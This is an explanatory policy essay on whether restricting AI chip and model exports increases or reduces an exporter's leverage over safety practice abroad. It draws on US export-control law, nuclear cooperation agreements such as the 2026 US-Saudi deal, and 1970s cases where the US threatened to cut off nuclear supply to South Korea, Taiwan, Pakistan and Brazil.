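# Do Export Controls on AI Increase or Reduce a Country's Leverage over Safety Practice Abroad?

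## What does it take for an exporter to influence safety practice abroad?

An export control is a law that forbids sending a listed item abroad, or giving foreigners access to it, without a government license. The United States has restricted its nuclear exports since the 1950s and sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Analysts disagree about whether such restrictions help a government get other countries to handle a dangerous technology safely. Some argue that restrictions give a state something to bargain with, which is how the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the thinking behind the Biden administration's last rule on AI exports. Others argue, as in The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), that restrictions work for a while but then create lasting rival suppliers, so the exporter loses its customers and its influence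 over them.

### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that each item on the bureau's control list has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. A company that wants to ship a listed item checks whether the item needs a license for its destination and, if so, applies for one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and recommend approval or denial. The government may allow the sale of an item to an ally but not to an adversary, and it can refuse to license even an unlisted item if the buyer is a known weapons proliferator.

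A license can also carry conditions, which an exporting government could use to ask for something about safety. Officials check some buyers before approving a sale and visit some afterwards, mostly to look for diversion, which means passing the item, or its use, to a party the license excludes. How firm the conditions are depends on the agency that enforces them. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that officials at the reviewing departments said the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. The Bureau answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

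American jurisdiction over a controlled item continues after the first sale. If a firm in Malaysia resells a controlled chip to a firm in a third country, the sale is a re-export and may need an American license even though no American takes part. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), an American company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California also makes a "deemed export" to that employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The Bureau's stated policy is to approve these licenses if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions, which normally include a yearly report on the employee's status.

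Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter instead of publishing a rule. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished June 2026 letter to the AI developer Anthropic that cut off foreign access to two frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time.

How much an exporter can still withhold after a sale depends on the item. Anyone who holds a trained AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model and alter it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can end a customer's access at any time, but one that publishes them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can no longer withhold the model. Chips fall in between because a buyer keeps the ones it has but will want the next generation, which the exporter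 can withhold.

### Safety, nonproliferation and security

Nuclear trade has the longest record of governments attaching conditions to a dangerous technology. A power reactor splits atoms, usually of uranium, to produce heat, and it needs fresh fuel for as long as it runs. Most reactors use enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. Further enrichment produces material for a bomb. Reprocessing chemically treats spent fuel to recover plutonium, which can also be used in a reactor or a weapon. Obtaining material usable in a weapon is widely thought to be the hardest step in building one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014). Governments therefore worry far more about the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants than about the spread of reactors.

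The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "safeguards" to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It keeps account of the material and sends inspectors. The term is confusing because these safeguards do nothing to prevent a meltdown, and AI companies use the same word for measures that stop people misusing a model.

An exporter might want safety practice, nonproliferation or security from a buyer. Safety practice is what developers and operators do to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, such as testing and incident reporting. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from reaching more states or groups. Security means protecting material, chips or model weights against theft and diversion. A buyer can deliver any one of these without the others. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, for example, requires an agreement with the buyer's government,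 known as a 123 agreement, before any significant nuclear export. The statute sets nine criteria for these agreements, including IAEA safeguards, physical security, a ban on explosive use, and American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses the supplied material. None of the nine, as the Congressional Research Service lists them, concerns how well the buyer runs its reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of exporting countries, did include safety in its 2011 criteria for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, as a commitment separate from physical protection.

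The aims of protecting a technology and making sure it is safe can also conflict. Suppliers sometimes build an enrichment plant as a "black box", whose operators are not allowed to see how its sensitive parts work. When the European firm Urenco equipped a plant in New Mexico, it kept the operating company's staff from seeing the details of the centrifuges during assembly. This served nonproliferation and protected Urenco's trade secrets, but someone still had to judge whether the equipment was safe, so the contract let American regulators examine whatever they needed. A foreign regulator who wants to test an American AI model faces a similar problem if the weights never leave the company's servers, and has no such contract to rely on.

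### Control, diffusion and leverage

For a December 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Sam Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, academics and company staff in the United States, the Gulf and India about how widely Washington should share its AI. He sorted their answers into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. He warned that these categories are crude and that some people want controls on chips but not on software.

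Supporters of control would keep the most advanced chips, data centers and model weights within a small group of close allies, leaving out countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This is a policy of denial, meaning that the excluded countries are refused supply whatever they offer in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in a memo of June 2024. He expected AI to transform military and economic power within a few years, so he saw a data center in the Gulf as a strategic asset that the host government could spy on or seize. There is also a safety argument for control. American companies and regulators have outsized influence over safety as long as most of the world's computing power is American. The race between the United States and China already tempts both to cut corners, and each new competitor at the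 frontier would leave everyone less room for testing. On this view, nonproliferation improves safety without requiring any foreign government's agreement.

Supporters of diffusion want American technology in as many foreign markets as possible, as early as possible. They expect influence to come from commercial presence, meaning a supplier's continuing role in a market through sales, service, financing and staff. Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride, analysts who share this view, want the United States to spread its governance standards together with its products. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, argued that whoever exports AI also exports the political and cultural values built into it. Supporters tend to expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, so that a lead of a year or two in the best models matters little. They also worry that the UAE and India, which had tentatively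 joined American-led work on AI safety, would abandon it if Washington cut their access to chips and models.

An exporter seeking leverage supplies those who accept stated obligations and stops if they break them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted to use chip licenses this way. The conditions that Winter-Levy lists under their approach have different aims. Reporting AI incidents, setting up a national AI safety institute and holding companies to the G7's voluntary code for AI developers are about safety practice. Protecting model weights from theft and keeping a register of chips are about security. Requiring data centers to know their customers partly serves both aims. O'Keefe would have limited the demands to rules "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI". Others would ask for much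 more, from removing equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei to votes at the United Nations and access to military bases.

Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving toward leverage, and its export rule of January 2025 supported his view, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule within months. Its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 leans toward diffusion. The plan calls for selling the whole range of American AI abroad, from hardware to standards, so that other countries do not adopt a rival's. Sriram Krishnan, one of the officials involved, put it as "Winning the AI race = market share". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes this remark and disputes it.

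### When does a buyer comply?

The simple arithmetic model below helps show where the disagreement lies. It is only an illustration. It does not come from any source, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a foreign government wants American chips, and Washington asks it to adopt some safety practice in return. Let p be the chance that the government gets the chips if it complies, and q the chance that it gets them anyway if it does not. Let B be what the chips are worth to it over and above its outside option, which is the best it can do without the supplier, by buying elsewhere or building its own. Let c be the cost of complying. A government that complies can expect p × B and pays c. A government that refuses can expect q × B and pays nothing. It therefore complies if

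(p − q) × B > c.

The left-hand side is the exporter's leverage, meaning the most it can ask for before the buyer walks away. For example, B could be 100 and c could be 30.

| What the exporter does | p | q | B | (p − q) × B | Does the buyer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional supply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Supply regardless of conduct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Denial regardless of conduct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | No |
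| Conditional supply, after an arbitrary cut-off | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Conditional supply, after an arbitrary cut-off and a new substitute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 25 | No |

An exporter that sells to everyone or to no one has zero leverage, because nothing the buyer does will change what it gets. An arbitrary cut-off makes the buyer doubt that it will be rewarded for complying, which lowers leverage from 80 to 50, still enough for the buyer to comply. If a substitute then halves B, leverage falls to 25 and the buyer refuses. A substitute alone would not cause a refusal, because p would still be 0.9 and leverage would be 40.

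Research on coercion supports the emphasis on p − q. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book on nuclear bargaining, Pauly reports estimates that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time. He argues that coercers work hard to make their threats believable but neglect to assure the target that giving in will spare it. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He saw p and q as equal, and he stopped cooperating. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro likewise argue that coercion needs believable assurances as much as believable threats, and that a reputation for restraint helps make assurances believable.

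The case closest to an export control is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which Pauly discusses in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, so B was about as large as it could be. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions in late August, Roosevelt added two conditions, and when they came back in November, he added ten more demands. Tokyo concluded that no concession would bring the oil back, and chose war. The logic probably applies to chip exports too, though the numbers from Pauly's field do not carry over directly, because a government buying chips in 2026 has less at stake and is usually on friendlier terms with Washington.

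An exporter with leverage over security may have little left over safety, though the two are easy to confuse. Every demand uses up some of the exporter's leverage. If an exporter has leverage of 50 and asks for a chip register and the removal of Huawei equipment, which together cost the buyer 40, it has 10 left for safety. Safety practice may also be harder to check. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but whether a company tests its models seriously is much harder to see from outside, and an exporter that cannot spot violators will go on supplying them. If it catches only a quarter of them, a buyer that cheats still has about a 0.7 chance of supply. Leverage is then 20, even though p and B have not changed, and a demand that costs the buyer 30 fails.

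### What past sales and past refusals do

Much of the quarrel between diffusion and restriction is about how an exporter's past conduct changes B and p.

An exporter's past presence in a country should raise B, because cloud computing and AI software have high switching costs, and a country that has built its systems on American products loses more by giving them up. But presence may also raise q, the buyer's estimate of the chance that sales will continue whatever it does. A supplier with a large business in a country may be unwilling to shut it down, and the buyer will know this. If presence lifts B to 150 but q is 0.8, leverage is 15. Many supporters of diffusion would be reluctant to use the bargaining position it builds.

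Past denial is harder to assess, because its effect depends on whom the exporter denied and why. Cutting off a buyer who broke its obligations lowers q for everyone watching and so increases the exporter's leverage, but cutting off buyers who had done nothing wrong lowers p. President Macron of France raised this second concern at the G7 summit in June 2026, when he warned what would follow if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* likewise argues that allies and neutral countries may start to build AI insulated from American policy if that policy looks unpredictable. Slow delivery can also do some damage. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington, yet its partner Microsoft still waited a long time for licenses.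 Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government cited the delays as proof that the Americans were unreliable.

Denial also lowers B if it pushes buyers to find or fund a substitute. A 2026 Lawfare article calls this the rational response to being refused. After Washington restricted its chip purchases, Saudi Arabia put $400 million into the Chinese AI company Zhipu. American export law calls this problem foreign availability. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to consider whether a buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere, because controlling such an item loses American firms sales without stopping buyers from getting it.

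Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that in late 2024 China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for export, so a buyer refused by the United States had no other supplier. They can add that China was going to build up its chip industry whatever Washington's policy toward third countries. If B is shrinking anyway, the exporter should strike its bargains early, and the later appearance of substitutes does not prove that restriction caused them. Which side people take in this dispute depends largely on how much of a substitute's growth they attribute to export denials.

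The model holds c fixed, and this assumption biases it against diffusion more than any other. Unlike nonproliferation, safety also benefits the buyer, because a reactor accident or an AI failure first hurts the country where it happens. A buyer that recognizes this will adopt some safety practices without pressure. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, an advocacy piece published by From the New World, claims that American firms abroad train developers, work with universities and shape local norms, and that these ties outlast changes of government. Fred McGoldrick, a former State Department official, similarly valued nuclear agreements for the contacts they create between laboratories and officials. Neither source measures the effect of these ties, but if the norms and learning they spread lowered c from 30 to 20, a leverage of 25 would again be enough.

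Alliances and pride are also hard to fit into this calculation. Governments often trade in dangerous technology for the sake of the wider relationship. For some American policymakers, this was a main reason for the nuclear agreements with India and Russia. A supplier with that motive will not stop deliveries over a missed safety report. Pride makes conditions harder to accept, whatever they require. One industry source told Winter-Levy that a published chip quota for each country would work as a "trustometer", showing every government how far Washington trusts it compared with its neighbors. A ministry that would have accepted inspections as part of a private deal might well refuse them if they came with such a public comparison.

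## What did other countries accept in return for American nuclear supply?

Nearly every country that has signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States (a 123 agreement) has accepted its standard nonproliferation terms, but few have agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 such agreements in force, and only those with the UAE and Taiwan include that commitment.

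### From a ban to Atoms for Peace

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned the transfer of nuclear material, equipment and technology to every other country. Washington even limited what it told Britain, its partner in building the first atomic bombs. By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons anyway. The Eisenhower administration decided that withholding nuclear technology was unlikely to work and might weaken its ability to manage the growth of nuclear energy, as Nephew explains in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2020).

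In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear knowledge for peaceful purposes and create an international agency to hold a stockpile of nuclear material. Three years of negotiation produced the IAEA, whose statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and guard against military use.

Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, and the new section 123 replaced the ban with bilateral agreements. Research reactors soon spread around the world. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist countries until the late 1970s. Buyers of enriched fuel therefore had almost no alternative, but the United States required little of them under the 1954 terms.

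India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Partly in response, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which added most of the conditions that partners face today. The table compares the two sets of terms, based on Nephew's summary of the law.

| Subject | 1954 act | Since the 1978 act |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Whatever the agreement specifies | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in the partner country, and continuing safeguards on everything under the agreement |
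| Military use | No military use of supplied material | No military or explosive use of anything under the agreement |
| Retransfer to a third country | Only as the agreement allows | Only with American consent |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No condition | Only with American consent, for material under the agreement |
| Right of return | None | Washington may demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends or breaks IAEA safeguards |
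| Physical security | Whatever the agreement specifies | Adequate protection, and American approval of the places that store the most sensitive material |

The act extends these conditions to whatever a partner makes with sensitive technology from the United States.

Safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material are called "full-scope" safeguards. Without them, a government could open its American-supplied reactor to inspectors while running a second program that nobody inspected. Most partners gave up little by accepting full-scope safeguards as a condition of American supply, because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty already requires members without nuclear weapons to accept them from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the Congressional Research Service's 2014 count, only India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the treaty.

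A president can waive any of the conditions by finding that requiring it would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or endanger the common defense, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. In 2006 Congress passed a special law to permit an agreement with India, which was outside the NPT and had no full-scope safeguards. India, whose nuclear test had prompted the 1978 act, got access to American supply without meeting one of the act's central conditions. Other governments could reasonably conclude that the United States might excuse a partner it considered important enough.

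### How a consent right works

The United States keeps a right of consent over nuclear material after selling it, so American influence can last for decades. If a utility in a partner country burns American uranium fuel in a reactor, the spent fuel, including the plutonium formed inside it, is "US-obligated". Before the utility can reprocess that fuel or ship it to another country for reprocessing, its government must get Washington's consent. The same applies to fuel from another supplier if the utility irradiates it in a reactor that the United States supplied under the agreement.

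Washington can refuse, approve a single request, or approve a whole program in advance. Japan has advance consent to reprocess spent fuel from its civilian power program, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group. South Korea got much less, because its agreement allows enrichment to below 20 percent only if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. Advance consent is valuable to the partner because it can build a plant knowing it will be able to use it. For the same reason, Washington gives up much of its bargaining power when it grants advance consent.

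A country that mines its own uranium and enriches it in centrifuges it designed itself does not need American consent, because nothing in the process is US-obligated. This gap is why many in Congress wanted partners to renounce enrichment and reprocessing entirely, whatever the origin of the material. The right of return is also hard to enforce. Washington can use it only after a serious breach, and would then need help from the government that committed it. Spent fuel is also intensely radioactive and difficult to move. The right probably matters more as a deterrent and as legal grounds for ending supply than as a way to recover material.

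### Who gave up fuel-making, and who refused

In 2009 the UAE agreed to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment American officials came to call the "gold standard". Members of Congress often use the phrase to cover adopting the IAEA's Additional Protocol as well. Ordinary full-scope safeguards cover places where a country has declared nuclear material. The Additional Protocol also gives inspectors access to sites such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and lets them ask to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA developed it in the 1990s, after Iraq and North Korea showed how much ordinary inspections could miss.

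The Emirati promise was conditional, since the UAE can seek to revise the agreement if Washington gives a neighbor more permissive terms. The UAE bought its reactors from South Korea, so American influence in this case did not depend on selling the plant. Nephew notes that many reactors under construction use American technology and intellectual property even though firms from other countries are building them. An exporter can have some leverage over other countries' sales as long as the sellers rely on its technology.

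Other partners would not accept as much. Vietnam's intention to buy fuel on the international market appears only in the preamble to its 2014 agreement, as a political commitment rather than a legal one. In return, Washington pledged to support a reliable fuel market. The binding part of the agreement is an ordinary consent right over US-obligated material. Talks with Jordan had stopped by the end of 2014. The Congressional Research Service took some key states' unwillingness to accept extra constraints, and the decline of the American nuclear industry, as signs that American influence in this area was limited.

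These refusals are hard to explain by the price of fuel, since Menton points out that most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. A government with no plans to enrich can still object to promising that it never will, either because it wants to keep the option or because it resents a restriction that Japan does not face. In the model from the previous section, this objection is a high cost of compliance, c, even though the promise would not change the country's current conduct.

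Nephew, a former State Department official, doubts that the promise not to enrich is worth demanding, because a government can revoke it and the demand makes American exports harder to sell. He would rather give inspectors more access and sanction partners that start enriching after signing an agreement. Defenders of the gold standard can reply that a complete ban is simpler to enforce, because any enrichment plant is a violation and nobody has to argue about its purpose.

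### The Saudi negotiations

Saudi Arabia resisted the gold standard for more than a decade, refusing requests from successive American administrations to adopt the Additional Protocol and to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would not insist on the Additional Protocol. The two governments signed an agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on August 24.

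Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The initial limit is 5 percent, which is enough for reactor fuel, and a further study could raise it to 20 percent. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, warns that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States has not committed to supplying an enrichment plant, and the agreement rules out sharing centrifuge designs. The joint study could well end in a refusal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country with no power reactors.

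In place of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA will carry out. Inspectors can visit "covered sites", where the United States and Saudi Arabia work together, at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They would apparently have no new right to inspect Saudi nuclear work elsewhere, though Menton finds the public text unclear on this point. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies objected in AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without asking for the best safeguards available.

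Saudi Arabia did agree to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors and fuel, a term meant to favor American companies, and a confidential side letter reportedly gives those companies some exclusivity. Asking for sales may have left Washington with less leverage over inspections, but the public text does not show whether the negotiators accepted weaker inspections in exchange for sales.

Competition from other suppliers explains only part of the American retreat. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. This was believable for reactors, which Washington wanted to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* lists Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies as approved bidders in 2024. It was much less believable for enrichment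 technology, which Washington wanted to withhold. Neither China nor Russia has supplied the kingdom with that technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors together with fuel for their lifetime.

As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect after December 14 unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. President Trump could veto such a measure, and congressional aides doubted that Congress had the votes to override him. He has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the signed text contains no such condition. Adding a demand after signing gives a buyer reason to doubt that compliance will bring supply, much as Roosevelt's added conditions did in the 1941 talks with Japan.

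Other countries may also get the same concession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks what the next buyer will want. The UAE could now invoke its revision clause, and if it gained the right to enrich, Taiwan would be the only partner still bound by the gold standard.

Safety practice has played little part in this dispute. Wright said that the agreements uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety, but the objections in Congress are about enrichment and inspections. Safety comes up indirectly in the Arms Control Association's discussion of a possible "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi nuclear regulator might need information about the plant to do its job, and the association lists this as a way secrets could leak. Urenco faced the same problem in New Mexico, but in the Saudi case the regulator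 belongs to the country that the black box is meant to keep out.

### Did supply win the commitments?

A signed agreement is poor evidence that American supply changed a country's behavior. A government with no interest in making nuclear fuel loses little by promising not to, so it may sign, buy American goods, and behave as it would have anyway. The more often this happens, the more the list of agreements overstates American leverage.

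To some extent, countries clearly accepted terms that they had already met or would have met anyway. NPT members had accepted full-scope safeguards and renounced nuclear weapons before they signed anything under the 1978 act. The Additional Protocol is in force in 144 states, far more than have nuclear agreements with the United States, so American supply is unlikely to have been the reason for most of them. The Emirati and Saudi cases are also consistent with this explanation. Saudi ministers had said since 2019 that they wanted the full fuel cycle, and the crown prince had said that his country would match an Iranian bomb. Renouncing the full fuel cycle would probably have been a much greater sacrifice for Riyadh than for Abu Dhabi. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two agreements are 17 years and several changes of administration apart.

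The University of Maryland dissertation *U.S. Nuclear Energy Cooperation and Partner Country Nonproliferation* offers better evidence that supply has an effect of its own. It examines several periods of American cooperation with Japan, South Korea and China, all of which wanted American help to build nuclear power. It covers what each government did as well as what it signed, and considers nuclear trade alongside the country's wider security and economic ties to the United States.

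The dissertation finds that negotiating and renegotiating the terms of supply could bring new nonproliferation commitments, especially from countries that were short of energy and relied on foreign technology. Supply combined with security cooperation often won detailed promises that security cooperation alone could not. This is the most useful finding on causation, because it suggests that nuclear supply added something to existing alliances. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* also emphasizes the whole relationship with Washington, and adds that American policymakers have often failed to put nonproliferation first when it mattered.

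Siegel (2019), in *Nuclear Energy Cooperation as a Means to Achieving Nuclear Nonproliferation*, finds that South Korea's desire for energy security made it more willing to accept nonproliferation commitments in the 1970s, and that American influence fell as South Korea built its own nuclear industry. If South Korea had been willing to make these commitments regardless, its growing independence should have made little difference. American leverage seems instead to have shrunk as South Korea's alternatives to American supply improved. But Washington was also threatening South Korea over its weapons plans in the 1970s, so American supply cannot fully explain why it accepted the commitments.

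China is a harder test, because it already had nuclear weapons and was not an American ally. *The effect of U.S. nuclear energy cooperation on recipient states' nonproliferation policies* (Siegel, 2017) compares several periods of US-Chinese nuclear trade. It finds that the amount the United States supplied mattered less to China's conduct than the terms of cooperation and America's wider role in shaping the nonproliferation regime and influencing other suppliers. Congress had made export licenses for China depend on a certification that Beijing was meeting nonproliferation conditions, which shows how a supplier can set terms for a buyer before it has sold much. Siegel expected American influence to decline as China lost interest in American technology, whatever happened to the American nuclear industry.

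These three studies overlap and should not be counted as independent confirmations. Siegel also worked at the University of Maryland, and his two papers cover two of the dissertation's three countries. All three countries sought American help, so the research cannot show what similar countries promised when they bought from other suppliers or went without. The most likely explanation is that American supply won some commitments from governments that badly needed it, mostly while the terms were still being negotiated, and that many other partners signed because the terms required little that they minded giving.

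The Maryland dissertation finds that civil nuclear cooperation had limited short-run effect on how partners behaved after they made their commitments. Their behavior improved over time in all three cases, but the dissertation attributes this to their acceptance of global norms and their own reasons for opposing proliferation. It concludes that the United States would often use its effort more efficiently by strengthening multilateral agreements or helping countries build their own capacity for nonproliferation.

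The dissertation also finds that American influence became harder to maintain when Washington kept changing its demands or departed from the multilateral rules. Washington arguably did both in the Saudi agreement. In 2011 the United States pushed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make the Additional Protocol, or a comparable arrangement with the IAEA, a condition for selling enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association argues that Washington set a precedent for other suppliers by setting this condition aside for Saudi Arabia.

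## When did the threat of a cut-off change a country's nuclear plans?

In the 1970s the United States tried to stop South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil from acquiring plants that could make material for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plans. Pakistan lost the plant it had ordered but found another way to make a bomb, and Brazil kept its deal after accepting extra safeguards. All four disputes were about nonproliferation, so they cannot show whether similar threats would have changed how safely countries ran their reactors.

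*Nuclear Leverage*, a 2013 article by Peter Tzeng in the *Nonproliferation Review*, reconstructs the South Korean, Pakistani and Brazilian cases from hundreds of declassified American documents. Tzeng divides Washington's nuclear leverage into technology, financing and fuel. Washington could refuse to export reactors, withhold loans from the Export-Import Bank (a government bank that finances foreign purchases of American goods), or stop supplying enriched uranium. It could also threaten to withdraw support outside nuclear trade, such as aid, arms sales and military protection.

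### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea wanted a bomb largely because it doubted that American troops would stay. President Nixon announced in 1969 that allies should take more responsibility for their own defense, and in March 1970 his administration told President Park Chung-hee that it would cut the American force in South Korea from 63,000 troops to 42,000. In December 1974 Park secretly decided to pursue nuclear weapons. His government then negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant, which could have supplied the plutonium for a bomb.

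Washington threatened to end its help with South Korea's civilian nuclear program and, more seriously, to withdraw its remaining troops. Without those troops, it would have been some time before South Korea could deter the North by itself. The threat was credible because the United States had already begun to withdraw. American officials also gave President Park reasons to rely on the United States. In August 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told him that the United States could deter Soviet nuclear threats but South Korea could not, and that a South Korean bomb would give the Soviets an excuse to make such threats.

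South Korea dropped the plant, a decision Cleary dates to December 1975. American newspapers reported it at the end of January 1976, when officials in Seoul said that strong American pressure had forced them to cancel. The United States had also persuaded France, the seller, to accept the cancellation.

Park and his advisers had gone ahead partly because they hoped Washington would get used to a South Korean bomb, as it had to Israel's. In the model from the first section, they began with a high q, the chance that American support would continue whatever they did, and the direct threat lowered it. Washington was less strict afterwards. The Carter administration let South Korea acquire a laboratory for examining used fuel, where staff could practice an important part of reprocessing, and asked only for a limit on its size.

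Taiwan also gave up its reprocessing work under American pressure. It too had an American security guarantee, and for most of the decade it had almost nowhere else to buy enriched uranium, but it did not comply at once. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book on American nonproliferation policy, Julia Macdonald offers two possible reasons for the delay. Taiwan may have thought it could hide the work, or it may have believed the American threats but carried on because it feared the United States would abandon it regardless. In the second case, a stronger threat would not have helped.

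### Pakistan

Pakistan began its weapons program after India defeated it in 1971, and sped it up after India's nuclear test in 1974. In February 1976 it turned to France for a reprocessing plant. Pakistan's only power reactor was Canadian, so the United States had little leverage through reactor and fuel exports and could mainly threaten to withhold arms and aid.

The United States had embargoed arms sales to Pakistan during the 1965 war with India and lifted the embargo only in February 1975. Few weapons had arrived since, and Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, saw that a threat to withhold arms would change little for Pakistan. In August 1976 the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up reprocessing, and Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto refused. Kissinger held back the aircraft but did not want to stop all military aid, partly because Washington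 could threaten to cut off aid later only if it was still providing some. Pakistan was also useful to him for other purposes, and he had told a briefing that July that "non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

In April 1977 officials proposed to President Carter a larger package of military aid, economic aid and financing for a French reactor. Carter favored only the sale of a less advanced aircraft. By September his administration had cut off development aid because of the reprocessing deal.

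Pressure on France worked better. The French government proposed changing the plant to produce a mixed fuel less suited to weapons, and when Pakistan rejected this, France cancelled the sale in 1978. American intelligence thought the cancellation would sharply reduce the odds of a Pakistani explosive program. But Abdul Qadeer Khan was already leading an effort to enrich uranium, which did not need the French plant.

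As evidence of Pakistan's enrichment program grew, the United States cut aid under the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law that barred aid to countries running enrichment plants outside safeguards. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. In January 1980 Carter offered $400 million in military and economic aid. Pakistan rejected this as too little, and within a year or so the Reagan administration had agreed to a new package lasting several years. The United States also made an exception to the Symington Amendment so that it could provide the aid. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

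### Brazil and its West German supplier

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Nobody had exported the full fuel cycle before. Brazil's military government wanted the technology for prestige and independence, and to overtake Argentina. The United States had already refused to sell Brazil enrichment technology, and in 1974 it stopped signing new contracts for enriched fuel. A CIA estimate concluded that Brazil chose West Germany mainly because the Germans were willing to provide an enrichment plant.

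The United States had great power over West Germany, which relied on American troops for its defense, but chose not to use it. The sale was worth at least $2 billion to the Germans and promised work for 300 companies during an economic slump. Kissinger decided against using the troops as pressure, and he and President Ford did not raise the deal when they met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in May, July and October 1975. In June, Kissinger told the German foreign minister that the safeguards were good enough, and the Germans signed later that month.

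Those safeguards were Washington's main achievement in the case. West Germany, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspections would cover know-how as well as equipment. For 20 years, inspectors would have access to any plant Brazil built using the same physical or chemical process as one West Germany had supplied, even if Brazil built it alone. German staff would also help manage the enrichment project.

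Carter had criticized the deal during his campaign, and soon after taking office he sent Vice President Walter Mondale to Bonn. Schmidt felt he could not back down, and in April 1977 West Germany confirmed it would go ahead. Rivalry between Western suppliers on different continents was a wider problem for Washington in these years.

The preprint *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) examines French, Canadian and West German exports to Asia in terms of what each supplier understood it was allowed to do.

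American policy also looked inconsistent to Brazil. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* recounts that Kissinger tried to accommodate Brazil while other officials and members of Congress argued for tighter rules on sensitive technology, which surprised the Brazilians.

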